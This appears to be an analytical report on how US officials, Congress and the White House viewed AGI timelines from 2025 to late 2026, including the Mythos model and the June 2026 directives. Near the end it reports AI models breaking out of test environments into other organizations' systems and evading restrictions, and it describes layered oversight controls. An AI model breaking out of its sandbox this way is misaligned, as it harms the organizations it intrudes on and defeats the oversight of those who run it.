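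The post contains a better argument than the one Sacks made. If methods spread between companies within months, a company whose AI accelerates its research may still not pull away from its rivals, because they will soon have the same advantage. The outcome depends on whether the company improves its AI faster than rivals can copy its methods. This is a good reason to doubt that one company will come to dominate, but progress could still be fast, since five companies could all accelerate together. For someone worried about losing control of AI, that might be worse than one company accelerating alone.

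A year later there was direct evidence. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, so the exact figure may be off. The estimate also doesn't measure how much faster the work went. If Claude had done its 26 percent instantly and the rest had taken as long as before, a 100-day project would have taken 74 days, which is a useful gain but nothing like a takeoff. At 90 percent, though, the same project would take 10 days, and Claude's share had grown rapidly in just half a year.

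Several American companies were still competing at the frontier, as Sacks had described, though he had not promised that the competition would continue. But under the same market conditions that he had taken as proof against it, AI had begun to do a substantial part of the research that produces better AI.

### Krishnan and "imminent AGI"

Sriram Krishnan, a technology investor who had become the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, made a similar claim on the same platform, writing that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He most likely wrote the post between mid-August and the first days of September 2025. Replies to it discuss GPT-5, released on August 7, and an OpenAI system's gold-medal score at an international programming contest, announced a few days later, and critics were already rebutting the post in early September.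 Secondary accounts disagree about the date. The best-known, a December 2025 MIT Technology Review article that its author partly reposted in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, quotes Krishnan directly after Sacks without dating either remark, so a reader could take both to be from the same week, or from December.

The date suggests that he thought GPT-5 had proved the notion wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, had promoted the model heavily, then admitted that the company "totally screwed up" parts of the launch. A faulty router sent users' questions to the wrong version of the model, the usage limits were tight, and many people disliked its new personality. As Transformer explained, GPT-5 was also not much larger than its predecessors. OpenAI could have given the name to o3, a reasoning model it had released in April, which would have made the same technical progress look more impressive.

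Krishnan did not say what he meant by "imminent". If he meant the next six months, GPT-5 was reasonable evidence, since it showed roughly what OpenAI had ready to sell. It was very weak evidence about 2028 or 2030. Even Gary Marcus, who treated GPT-5 as a vindication, by then put AGI about 8 to 15 years away, much sooner than the White House had expected in 2016.

Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, called the posts by Sacks and Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". Obsolete describes interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety that give the two officials a little support, since most said they expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier. But Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, stressed that over a longer period estimates had fallen from many decades to somewhere between a few years and 20. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at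 Berkeley, said the case for concern had never depended on AGI being imminent. If Russell is right, Krishnan's view of the timing, even if correct, would not show that the worry was a distraction.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025), Krishnan said at a conference in Washington on September 16 that winning the AI race came down to market share, and that the United States should make sure the world runs on American chips and models. The USCC had meant nearly the opposite ten months earlier, when it wanted to reach AGI first, after which the rest might hardly matter. A race for market share never ends, and it makes most sense if AI is going to be an important but fairly ordinary industry for a long time. Seeing the race this way makes it easier to understand why the administration allowed some chip sales to China that summer.

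The policy predated GPT-5. Vance had dismissed people worried about AI in Paris six months before the model's release, and Ball had a nearly complete plan by April. The model's poor reception gave Sacks and Krishnan a new argument for a position they already held.

By November 2025, Sacks had shifted his focus from the forecasts to the people who made them. He blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" funded by wealthy donors, according to Fortune (2025). In January 2026 he warned that pessimism could make the United States lose the AI race (Fortune 2026). Neither claim is evidence about when AGI will arrive, since donors can fund research that turns out to be right, and people can dislike a technology without having any view of its future.

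### Kratsios in Washington and New Delhi

Kratsios was more guarded than either of them and spoke mainly about carrying out the plan. He testified on it before a House subcommittee in January 2026, where members also asked him about the president's effort to override state AI laws. That dispute is about who should regulate AI, and an official could take either side regardless of when they expected AGI. Someone who expected it soon might want a strong federal law, or might want the states to act because Congress was too slow.

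In February Kratsios led the American delegation to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He told the other governments that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, arguing that bureaucracy and centralized control would stand in the way of its benefits, and invited them to build on American technology. At the first summit in the series, held at Bletchley Park in England in 2023, the United States, China and more than two dozen other countries had signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. An official who expected superintelligence within a few years could have given Kratsios's speech if they trusted American companies to handle it, but would have had trouble giving it if they doubted that any one country could make superintelligence safe.

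## Congress plans for AGI, 2025 to early 2026

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, introduced *S. 2604* (2025) on July 31, 2025, eight days after the White House published the AI Action Plan. The bill proposed a Pentagon committee devoted to AGI. Rounds was one of the four senators behind the 2024 roadmap that had asked for a definition of AGI. Within weeks of the bill's introduction, Sacks and Krishnan were telling the public that events had disproved predictions of imminent AGI. Congress still passed a revised version of the proposal as Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which President Trump signed on December 18.

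Trump's signature is weak evidence that he shared Rounds's concern, because he could not have rejected one committee without vetoing the whole act. The act is 1,259 pages long, according to *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026).

### A new name and no definition

Rounds had proposed an "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The compromise that House and Senate negotiators unveiled in December instead created an "Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee", with the same dates and members but different duties.

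| | S. 2604, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced artificial intelligence capabilities" |
| Definition of AGI | Potential to match or exceed human intelligence at most cognitive tasks | None |
| Forecasting | The "current trajectory" of technologies that would support AGI | The "forecasted trajectory", over several time horizons, of technologies that could enable AGI |
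| Rivals | Their progress toward the goal of AGI | Their possible paths in AI, including any pursuit of AGI |
| Strategy | Adopting AGI, with loans or purchase commitments as possible funding | Adopting and overseeing advanced AI, with ways for people to override it |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Congress gave no reason for the new name in the statute, and DefenseScoop reported none when the compromise appeared, but the other edits suggest one. Rounds had written as if AGI were achievable and America's rivals were trying to achieve it. The final wording, "any pursuit or development", leaves open whether they are, a question the USCC had skipped in 2024. A committee on AI "futures" would also still have work to do if AGI never arrived, and lawmakers could vote for it without agreeing on what AGI is.

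The negotiators did, however, add a duty for the committee to write policy for systems "more advanced than any existing" ones, including those that "approach or achieve" AGI. Without a definition of AGI, the committee will have to choose its own, and its view of how close AGI is will depend on that choice.

The forecasting duty is the closest the law comes to requiring a timeline, but it does not require a date or a probability. The committee could comply by describing what AI might look like in two, five and ten years. Congress listed the technologies to examine, from frontier models and AI agents to *neuromorphic computing*, which uses chips modeled on the brain. The breadth of the list suggests that the drafters did not assume today's methods would lead to AGI.

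The deputy secretary of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's second-ranking officer, co-chair the committee. The law also names the deputy heads of the armed services and the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries, and the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. The committee's report is due on January 31, 2027. It must have a public version and may have a classified annex. The committee expires on December 31, 2027.

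### No public sign of the committee

The Pentagon had until April 1, 2026 to set up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by the end of June that it had done so, and no later account of the committee's work seems to have appeared. The Pentagon may still have met the deadline, because the law does not require it to announce the committee or its meetings. Even if the committee started on time, it might meet only three or four times before its report is due, and its busy members may send junior staff in their place.

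On March 3, 2026, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asking for a staff briefing on the committee within 60 days. In the letter, which his office published in *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026), he said many experts thought AI might soon match or surpass people at various tasks, including AI research. He wanted the Pentagon to prepare for a variety of possibilities because "we do not know if this progress will occur rapidly or slowly".

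Banks suggested that the committee study whether AI could become so good at AI research that one country would gain an enduring lead, whether Chinese leaders were aiming for this, and whether the United States could detect a secret Chinese data center. He also asked for the Pentagon's current estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. These questions are important for judging how urgent AGI is, and his asking them in 2026 suggests that Congress still lacked good answers.

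The Pentagon's leaders prioritized speed. In an AI strategy released in January, Hegseth told the department to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. Kraus contrasts this with the more cautious provisions that Congress had just passed. The strategy is about using existing AI quickly, so it is not evidence of when the Pentagon expects AGI. But it suggests that a committee co-chaired by Hegseth's deputy would have trouble arguing for going slowly.

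The committee's connection to AGI was also easy to miss. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a summary for members of Congress, describes the committee without mentioning AGI.

### Two races

Members of both parties had discussed AGI at hearings before the law passed. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held one of these, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, on June 25, 2025. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who ran government affairs for the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, testified that the United States was in two races, one with China for economic, military and political advantage and another toward superintelligence. He called the second "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it.

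If Beall is right, going faster helps in the race with China but could be disastrous in the race to superintelligence. He therefore recommended tighter chip controls, faster military adoption of AI, and a classified program to test models for loss of control. If uncontrollable systems seemed imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with China about reducing the risk.

Beall told the committee that nobody knew when AGI would arrive, but that superintelligence could come "in the next several years". He was blunter in *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to an audience that included many technologists. He said the country had perhaps three years, or 1,000 days, and that the AGI race with China could not be won, "only survived". The difference may reflect the audience more than any change in his views.

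Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave the hearing's earliest date, saying that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. He told another member that Congress should be ready to discuss the resulting changes to society in three or four years, around 2028 or 2029. The two dates are compatible because the technology would exist before its effects became widespread. Clark was also asking for stronger chip controls and more government testing, and a short timeline made both seem more urgent. The third witness, the defense analyst Thomas Mahnken, thought it difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop.

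The members responded with alarm, but they gave no dates of their own:

- Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, showed a clip from *The Matrix* and said that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI".
- Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, said that "the first country to reach ASI", or artificial superintelligence, would probably be the century's superpower.
- Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, said that "anybody who doesn't feel urgency around this issue is not paying attention".
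- Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said he understood that AI "will soon have the capability to conduct its own research and development".

Only Moran addressed timing, and "soon" could mean almost anything. Torres described the stakes. Krishnamoorthi's claim about China resembles the one Jacob Helberg made for the USCC, and nobody at the hearing offered evidence that Beijing had an AGI program. Moran, a Republican, also asked where the red line should be. Beall, an AI safety advocate, put it at recursive self-improvement, meaning an AGI that could build its own successors. Moran said he absolutely agreed, but they didn't discuss how far away such a system was.

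### A few years or a few decades

Timing came up more directly on September 17, at the House Oversight Committee hearing *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). The chair, South Carolina Republican Nancy Mace, said that some experts thought AGI or "the singularity" was a few years away, while others thought it was decades away, if it was possible at all, and she did not choose between them. She later mentioned that people in the technology industry had told her "a thousand days or 2,000 days". Counted from the hearing, that would be June 2028 or March 2031.

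Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, gave the most detailed forecast. He cited METR's finding that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete doubles roughly every four to seven months. GPT-5 could do tasks that take a human engineer about two hours and 17 minutes. Two more doublings would bring that to just over nine hours, a full working day, between about May and November 2026. He leaned toward 2029 for AI that could build its own successors. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, the Democrats' witness, expected such AI to take longer and considered the idea still rather hypothetical.

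John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, also misstated Hammond's forecast at the hearing. When Mace brought up Elon Musk's prediction of a singularity as early as 2026, Hammond called that date "pretty aggressive". A few minutes later, McGuire attributed a 2026 prediction to Hammond, whose actual date was three years later.

Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, read aloud a passage in which the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any person at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion" and be the last invention people ever needed to make. Burlison then compared AI to the tractor, which let one farmer do the work of many, and said that the individual would still be essential. But unlike a tractor, which needs a driver, Good's machine could do its work without human engineers. Like Vance in his bank teller example, Burlison took an extreme forecast seriously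 but expected the economy to adjust as it had before.

Later that month, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, went much further with a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require companies to put their most advanced systems through an Energy Department testing program before deploying them, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that did not comply. The department would also have about a year to send Congress a plan for permanent federal oversight. If superintelligence seemed likely, the plan would have to include options for preventing or managing it, possibly by nationalizing the work.

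Hawley and Blumenthal defined superintelligence loosely, as a system that can work on its own for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Many researchers would call such a system AGI, so the bill's most drastic measures could apply well before anything far smarter than people existed. But those measures would apply only if superintelligence seemed likely, and the senators did not say when they thought that would be. The bill did not go as far as the outright bans that other lawmakers proposed in the fall of 2026.

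### Planning without a date

On September 18, the day after Mace's hearing, Representatives Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California, both Democrats, attended the Capitol forum on AGI that the Federation of American Scientists described in its January 2026 report. The forum's participants, about 80 in all, varied widely in their estimates of when AGI would arrive, though several noted that experts had come to expect it sooner. They broadly agreed that the government should take "no-regrets" steps, meaning steps worth taking whenever AGI arrived. Examples included war games about losing control of an AI system, regular exchanges of information with AI companies, and a coordination center modeled on the National Counterterrorism Center.

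The White House had used similar reasoning in 2016 to justify doing little about superintelligence, but the forum's participants wanted to prepare at once because they thought the risks could emerge too quickly for officials to put off planning until then. Their case is strongest for war games, which are cheap and useful practice for other crises. It is weaker for a new national center, which would need money and staff that the government might regret committing if AGI took forty years. The Future of Life Institute funded and helped organize the event. The event's rules kept remarks anonymous, so the report cannot show what Foster or Lieu believed about timing.

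If planning for AGI makes sense on any timeline, the planning committee in Section 1535 is weak evidence of when Congress expects AGI. Someone could fairly call the committee cheap insurance. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $5 million in officials' time. Suppose also that if AGI arrives, being unprepared would cost the country $1 trillion, and the committee has a one in a thousand chance of preventing that loss. The committee would then be worth having if the chance of AGI were above 0.5 percent.

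This objection is largely right. Congress gave the committee no money of its own, while the Pentagon's budget blueprint that year included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy (Axios, 2026). Most members were voting on the entire defense act and may never have read the section. Congress often gives such committees an end date, so this one's short life may not mean that its drafters expected something to happen soon. The law is better evidence that Congress now considers AGI worth a senior official's time. In 2024, four senators could only ask their colleagues to look into AGI, but by the end of 2025 the law required the military's second-ranking officer to do so.

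In June 2026, Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed that the Pentagon do considerably more. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), offered to the next defense bill, called for a permanent "AGI Preparedness Initiative" with specialist staff. It defined AGI more strictly than Rounds had, as systems that match or exceed human experts in a wide variety of domains. The Pentagon would have to assess the value of building AGI itself in a secure, centralized project, much as the USCC had wanted. It would also have to keep a classified database of China's military AI programs that included "assessed capability timelines", and teach every general and admiral about the "projected trajectory" of AGI.

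## Mythos and the directives of June 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because it was so good at finding flaws in software. The White House had spent two months arguing about the model by the time Representative Harrigan offered his amendment, which concerned AI that did not yet exist.

### What the model could do

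Almost all software contains mistakes, and some of them let an attacker crash a machine, steal data or take control of it. Finding these flaws used to require a rare kind of expert. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos could find them better than all but the most skilled people. Within a few weeks the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times.

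Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. The company wanted them to fix flaws before attackers got a similar model, which it expected to happen soon.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested Mythos. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model "a step up over previous frontier models", but adds that AI had already been improving rapidly at hacking. It reports continued progress on short hacking exercises and a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps.

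A jump in one skill is limited evidence about AGI, but Anthropic attributed the skill to the model's general coding and reasoning abilities, which AI research also depends on. Someone who already expected AI to automate its own research could reasonably see Mythos as a sign of progress toward that.

### The first response

A week before Anthropic's announcement, Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent questioned technology executives about the security of AI models on a call, according to a CNBC report summarized in *Vance, Bessent questioned tech giants on AI security before Anthropic's Mythos release* (Varghese, 2026). The heads of Anthropic, Google's parent company, OpenAI, Microsoft and two cybersecurity firms took part. Anthropic had been discussing the model with officials, so Vance and Bessent may already have known what was coming. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With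 Tech CEOs*, which dates the call to April, reports that a White House briefing on Mythos had alarmed Vance. Vance, who in Paris fourteen months earlier had dismissed hand-wringing about safety, told the executives, "We all need to work together on this."

On April 7, Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to make sure they were protecting their systems, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Ten days later, Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was preparing to meet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Boak and O'Brien, *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, 2026).

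The White House also reportedly stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, called this a kind of ad hoc licensing for a single model. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed almost as well as Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the British institute, but the government did not scrutinize its distribution in the same way. If the administration had held a settled view of what such models would soon be able to do, it would probably have treated the two more alike.

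### Bessent's figures

Bessent gave more specific figures about AI that spring than any other senior official. At a Wall Street Journal event in Washington on April 14, he called Mythos a "step function change in abilities", meaning a sudden jump. He put the United States three to six months ahead of China, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent calls Anthropic’s Mythos a breakthrough in China AI race* (2026).

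That lead is a gap between two countries and does not show how far either is from AGI. Although it is much shorter than the one or two years that the USCC's sources had given in 2024, Bessent dismissed the suggestion that China was catching up fast. "It's all logarithmic," he said, and catching up is very difficult once "you go from x to the 10th power to x to the 12th."

Bessent presumably meant exponential, since logarithmic growth slows down. If x is 10, the jump he described is a hundredfold. But a rival that is six months behind and improving at the same rate will make the same jump six months later. The lead becomes hard to close only if being ahead helps the leader improve faster, and Bessent gave no reason to think it does in the remarks Bloomberg quoted.

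Another figure, "a year, maybe 18 months", is harder to trace. *Scott Bessent has an urgent message for all Americans*, the Miami Herald's reprint of an article by TheStreet, attributes it to the same event, which it dates to April 15, and credits Bloomberg. Bloomberg's report gives the correct date, Tuesday, April 14, but contains neither the phrase nor the line quoted alongside it, that if America does not win in AI, "it's game over". Bessent had appeared at a conference held by the news site Semafor the day before, according to Semafor's *Bessent* (2026), so TheStreet may have combined remarks from more than one appearance.

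The article is also inconsistent about what would happen in that time. It first describes the period as the time before AI "starts defining daily life much more broadly", and reports that Bessent contrasted it with three years and five. Later, it describes the period as a window for winning the race with China. The first meaning is more likely, because the article ties it directly to Bessent's words, while the race window reads like the writer's own interpretation. If so, Bessent was predicting that AI would become part of most people's daily lives between about April and October 2027.

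Bessent was forecasting adoption, not AGI by October 2027. If banks, doctors and employers all used AI routinely by the summer of 2027, he would have been right even if the models had not improved since he spoke. The period is also unrelated to the three-to-six-month lead. The phrase comes from a secondhand account with at least one wrong date, so it is poor evidence for anything more precise.

At the event, Bessent also predicted growth in the American share of the world's computing power. He thought it had risen from the 30s to the 50s in percentage terms, and he cited studies that projected it would reach 70 or 80 percent "in a few years".

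A month later, in Beijing for a summit at which the two governments discussed AI guardrails, he told CNBC to expect "step function" gains like those of Mythos from Google and OpenAI, and said he was confident of a "smooth transition" to the new capabilities (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

### The order Trump would not sign

By May the administration had drafted an executive order under which companies could choose to let security agencies test their most advanced models for up to 90 days before release. After weeks of negotiating the text, agencies were still competing to run the testing. The Commerce Department wanted its testing center, CAISI, to stay in charge, while the intelligence agencies wanted to run it themselves. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested reviewing models the way the Food and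 Drug Administration reviews drugs, and Wiles rebuked him on social media.

Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues (2026) reported in *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* that Bessent had privately complained that Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, was not moving fast enough to protect critical infrastructure and the financial system. Their sources were anonymous officials, some of whom may have favored one side in the dispute.

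On May 21, Trump called off the signing a few hours before the ceremony, when some of the invited executives were already traveling to Washington. "I didn't want to do anything to get in the way of that lead," he told reporters, meaning the US lead over China. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. One source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted". Some sources in Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) said instead that several chief executives could not attend, but Trump's own explanation fits the lobbying better.

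Sacks had left his White House post in late March but still attended briefings on the order, where he reportedly indicated he would not oppose it. Kahn, citing Politico, reports that Sacks then told Trump he feared that the voluntary tests would become licensing in practice and slow down new models, and that a later administration could easily make them compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated they favored the tests, and more than 60 of Trump's supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, had signed a letter that week asking him to go further and require that powerful models be approved before release.

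Bessent's estimate of the lead makes Sacks's concern easier to understand, since a 90-day delay would use up all of a three-month lead or half of a six-month one. But the draft covered only the release of models, so a company could have kept using its model internally, and training the next one, while the government tested the first. Companies would therefore have lost some sales without the country necessarily losing much of its lead in research.

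Sacks and Bessent disagreed about what to do with models that companies had already built or were about to finish, and none of the reported arguments depended on when AGI would arrive.

### What the order of June 2 did

Trump signed an order twelve days later. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the shelved draft "nearly identical" to it. According to posts collected in *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*, Dean Ball, who had written most of the AI Action Plan, thought that the only major change was the cut from 90 days to 30 and that Sacks's side had lost.

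The section on frontier models in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) sets up the following process:

1. Within 60 days, or by August 1, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency develop classified tests of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold.
2. A company can ask the government whether a model it is developing crosses the threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, and designates a model that does as a "covered frontier model".
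3. The company can give the government access to that model for up to 30 days before it shares the model with "other trusted partners".
4. The company and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defenses early.

Every step is voluntary for the company, and Trump wrote that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026) points out that the 30 days come before release to partners, not to the public. A company that planned to give a model to a few banks on October 1 and to everyone else on December 1 could give the government access on September 1. Officials would then have the model one month before the banks and three months before the public.

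The rest of the order is mostly about defense. Agencies had 30 days to prioritize protecting their own networks, and the Treasury had 30 days to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could coordinate finding and fixing flaws. Trump also wanted rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get help with AI-based defenses.

The process is triggered by a skill the government has measured, not by a forecast. The order would still have been useful if AI progress had stopped the day Trump signed it, because Mythos already existed.

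Biden's 2023 compute threshold also avoided a forecast, and it could give an earlier warning, because officials can't measure hacking skill until a model is at least partly trained. But a test of skill can catch a dangerous model that needed little compute. Ball suspected that the agencies had classified the tests to hide their failure to agree on anything better than Biden's figure of 10^26 operations, but the secrecy makes his guess hard to check.

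The test also covers only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. A model that could automate AI research probably would qualify, because it would be very good at coding, but officials would learn only about its hacking ability from the designation.

### A new national security memorandum

On June 5, Trump signed NSPM-11, which rescinded and replaced Biden's NSM-25. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he wrote that AI "will be among the most transformative technologies to national security" in American history. This is a large claim, since it ranks AI with technologies such as aircraft and the atomic bomb, but it covers only national security and gives no date. An official could agree with it while expecting AI to change war a great deal and the wider economy only modestly. The memorandum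 does not mention AGI or superintelligence.

| | NSM-25, October 2024 | NSPM-11, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook for AI | Four drivers of progress that "show little sign of abating" | "Rapidly evolving capabilities", without an explanation |
| Frontier model | Defined by performance on public benchmarks or similar tests | Mentioned but not defined |
| Main testing body | The civilian AI Safety Institute, before release, with companies that volunteered | The security agencies, for the systems they use |
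| Tests of whether a model can build other dangerous models | Yes | None in the public text |
| Yearly work | Progress reports for at least five years | Reviews of agency guidance, with no end date |

NSPM-11 drops Biden's explanation of why he expected AI to keep improving, along with NSM-25's test for a narrow form of recursive self-improvement. The classified annex, due within 90 days, could restore either. CAISI was still testing models that companies volunteered. Trump also canceled NSM-25's "associated guidance". This presumably includes its companion framework, which prohibited some uses of AI and required safeguards for others.

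The new provisions concern control over suppliers. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable or alter an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, trace these rules to a dispute earlier in 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for lethal autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk. Trump evidently expected the government to go on buying the best models from companies, since a government that expected to build its own AGI soon would have less reason to worry about such contracts.

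Two provisions suggest that he also expected those models to keep changing quickly. The first requires an annual review of agencies' AI guidance and of the directive on autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and did not substantially revise until 2023. The second requires a plan, due within 90 days, for high-security computing sites "to support next-generation AI systems operating at scale". Such sites take years to build, so they make sense mainly for models that do not exist yet. But they depend on money from Congress, and the memorandum gives no size, cost or opening date. According to a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the sites are meant to "run" future systems, which is a much smaller undertaking than the AGI program the USCC had wanted.

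### Caution or speed

Commentators disagreed about what the June directives showed. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) saw a "more cautious, custodial stance" after a year and a half of deregulation. He cited the NSA's new role and the memorandum's requirement for rigorous testing and ban on unlawful surveillance. He attributed the change partly to Mythos and partly to evidence that advanced models had evaded their restrictions.

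Others thought the memorandum was mainly about speed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) connects the memorandum to a growing view in the White House that security agencies were adopting frontier AI too slowly. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), from the privacy group EPIC, says the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

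The second reading is stronger for NSPM-11. Adoption is the first of its four pillars, and agencies had 120 days to change their buying procedures so that staff could quickly get the most advanced models. Most of the testing that Klare cites is meant to let commanders rely on what they buy, much like the control research in the AI Action Plan. Even so, the change from Biden's policy was smaller than either side suggested. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official under Biden, found "more continuity than change", and the retired general Jack Shanahan told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break".

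Klare's reading fits the June 2 order better. It was the first time in his second term that Trump had set up a process for the government to examine models because of how they might be misused. Both directives make sense for a president who expects considerably better models within a year or two, even if he doesn't believe in AGI. He would want his agencies to get those models early and to delay his adversaries' access to them.

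### Models that "train themselves"

Bessent went further in an interview on June 24 (CNBC, 2026). He said that once a country leads in AI, its models "start working to train themselves", and it becomes very difficult for anyone to catch up. This supplies the reason that was missing in April. Bessent, a sitting cabinet secretary, was plainly describing recursive self-improvement, less than a year after Sacks had told the public that the prediction of a rapid takeoff was wrong.

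Bessent did not say when models would reach this stage, or how much of their own training they were already doing. He used the point to argue that the United States should write the world's rules for AI, an argument that is more persuasive if the American lead is permanent.

His economic expectations were much milder. Later in the interview he compared the AI boom to the 1990s, when office computers and the internet allowed a long expansion without much inflation, and saw "a very good chance" of a repeat. The American economy grew by about 4 percent a year in the late 1990s, which doubles output in about 18 years. Even in Paul Christiano's slow takeoff scenario, world output doubles in four years, which requires growth of about 19 percent a year.

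## Summer to December 2026: pacing, the Super Intelligence Force and talks with China

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), urging the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Five weeks earlier, Bessent had described models that "start working to train themselves".

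### The call to slow down

Such tools would take time to build and would need other countries' cooperation, so there is little reason to start now unless AI might soon do much of the research that produces better AI. The signatories evidently thought this could happen within a few years, though not necessarily that it was likely. Someone who put the chance at 10 percent could have signed.

Signing the letter involved some sacrifice, because people who work at AI companies often own shares in them, and the signatories were asking the government to be ready to slow their employers down. The letter is therefore better evidence of sincerity than a forecast in an interview. But the signatories spoke for themselves, and the letter only shows what the government had been told, which it may not have believed.

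In September Dario Amodei called for a slowdown. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, backed him, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Gary Marcus has complained that AI companies talk about AGI to justify their valuations. His complaint applies less well to a request for slower progress, since investors are paying for growth, although a chief executive who calls his product dangerously powerful is also advertising it.

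On September 14, by contrast, Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). His remark was about the risk from AI, not about when transformative AI would arrive.

### The White House accord

Fifteen days later Trump hosted Amodei, Musk and other technology executives at the White House, where they signed a voluntary agreement on AI safety. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both made promises to the Biden White House in 2023, were not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that companies should set up for their frontier models:

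1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical weapons.
2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

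Suppose a model in a hacking test gets onto the internet and into a hospital's network. The first layer should detect this, and the internal team should find out why the test environment was connected to the internet. The auditor would judge whether it could happen again, and the board committee would make sure managers had not shelved the auditor's report.

The example resembles earlier incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into other organizations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The accord asks companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access systems "in unintended ways".

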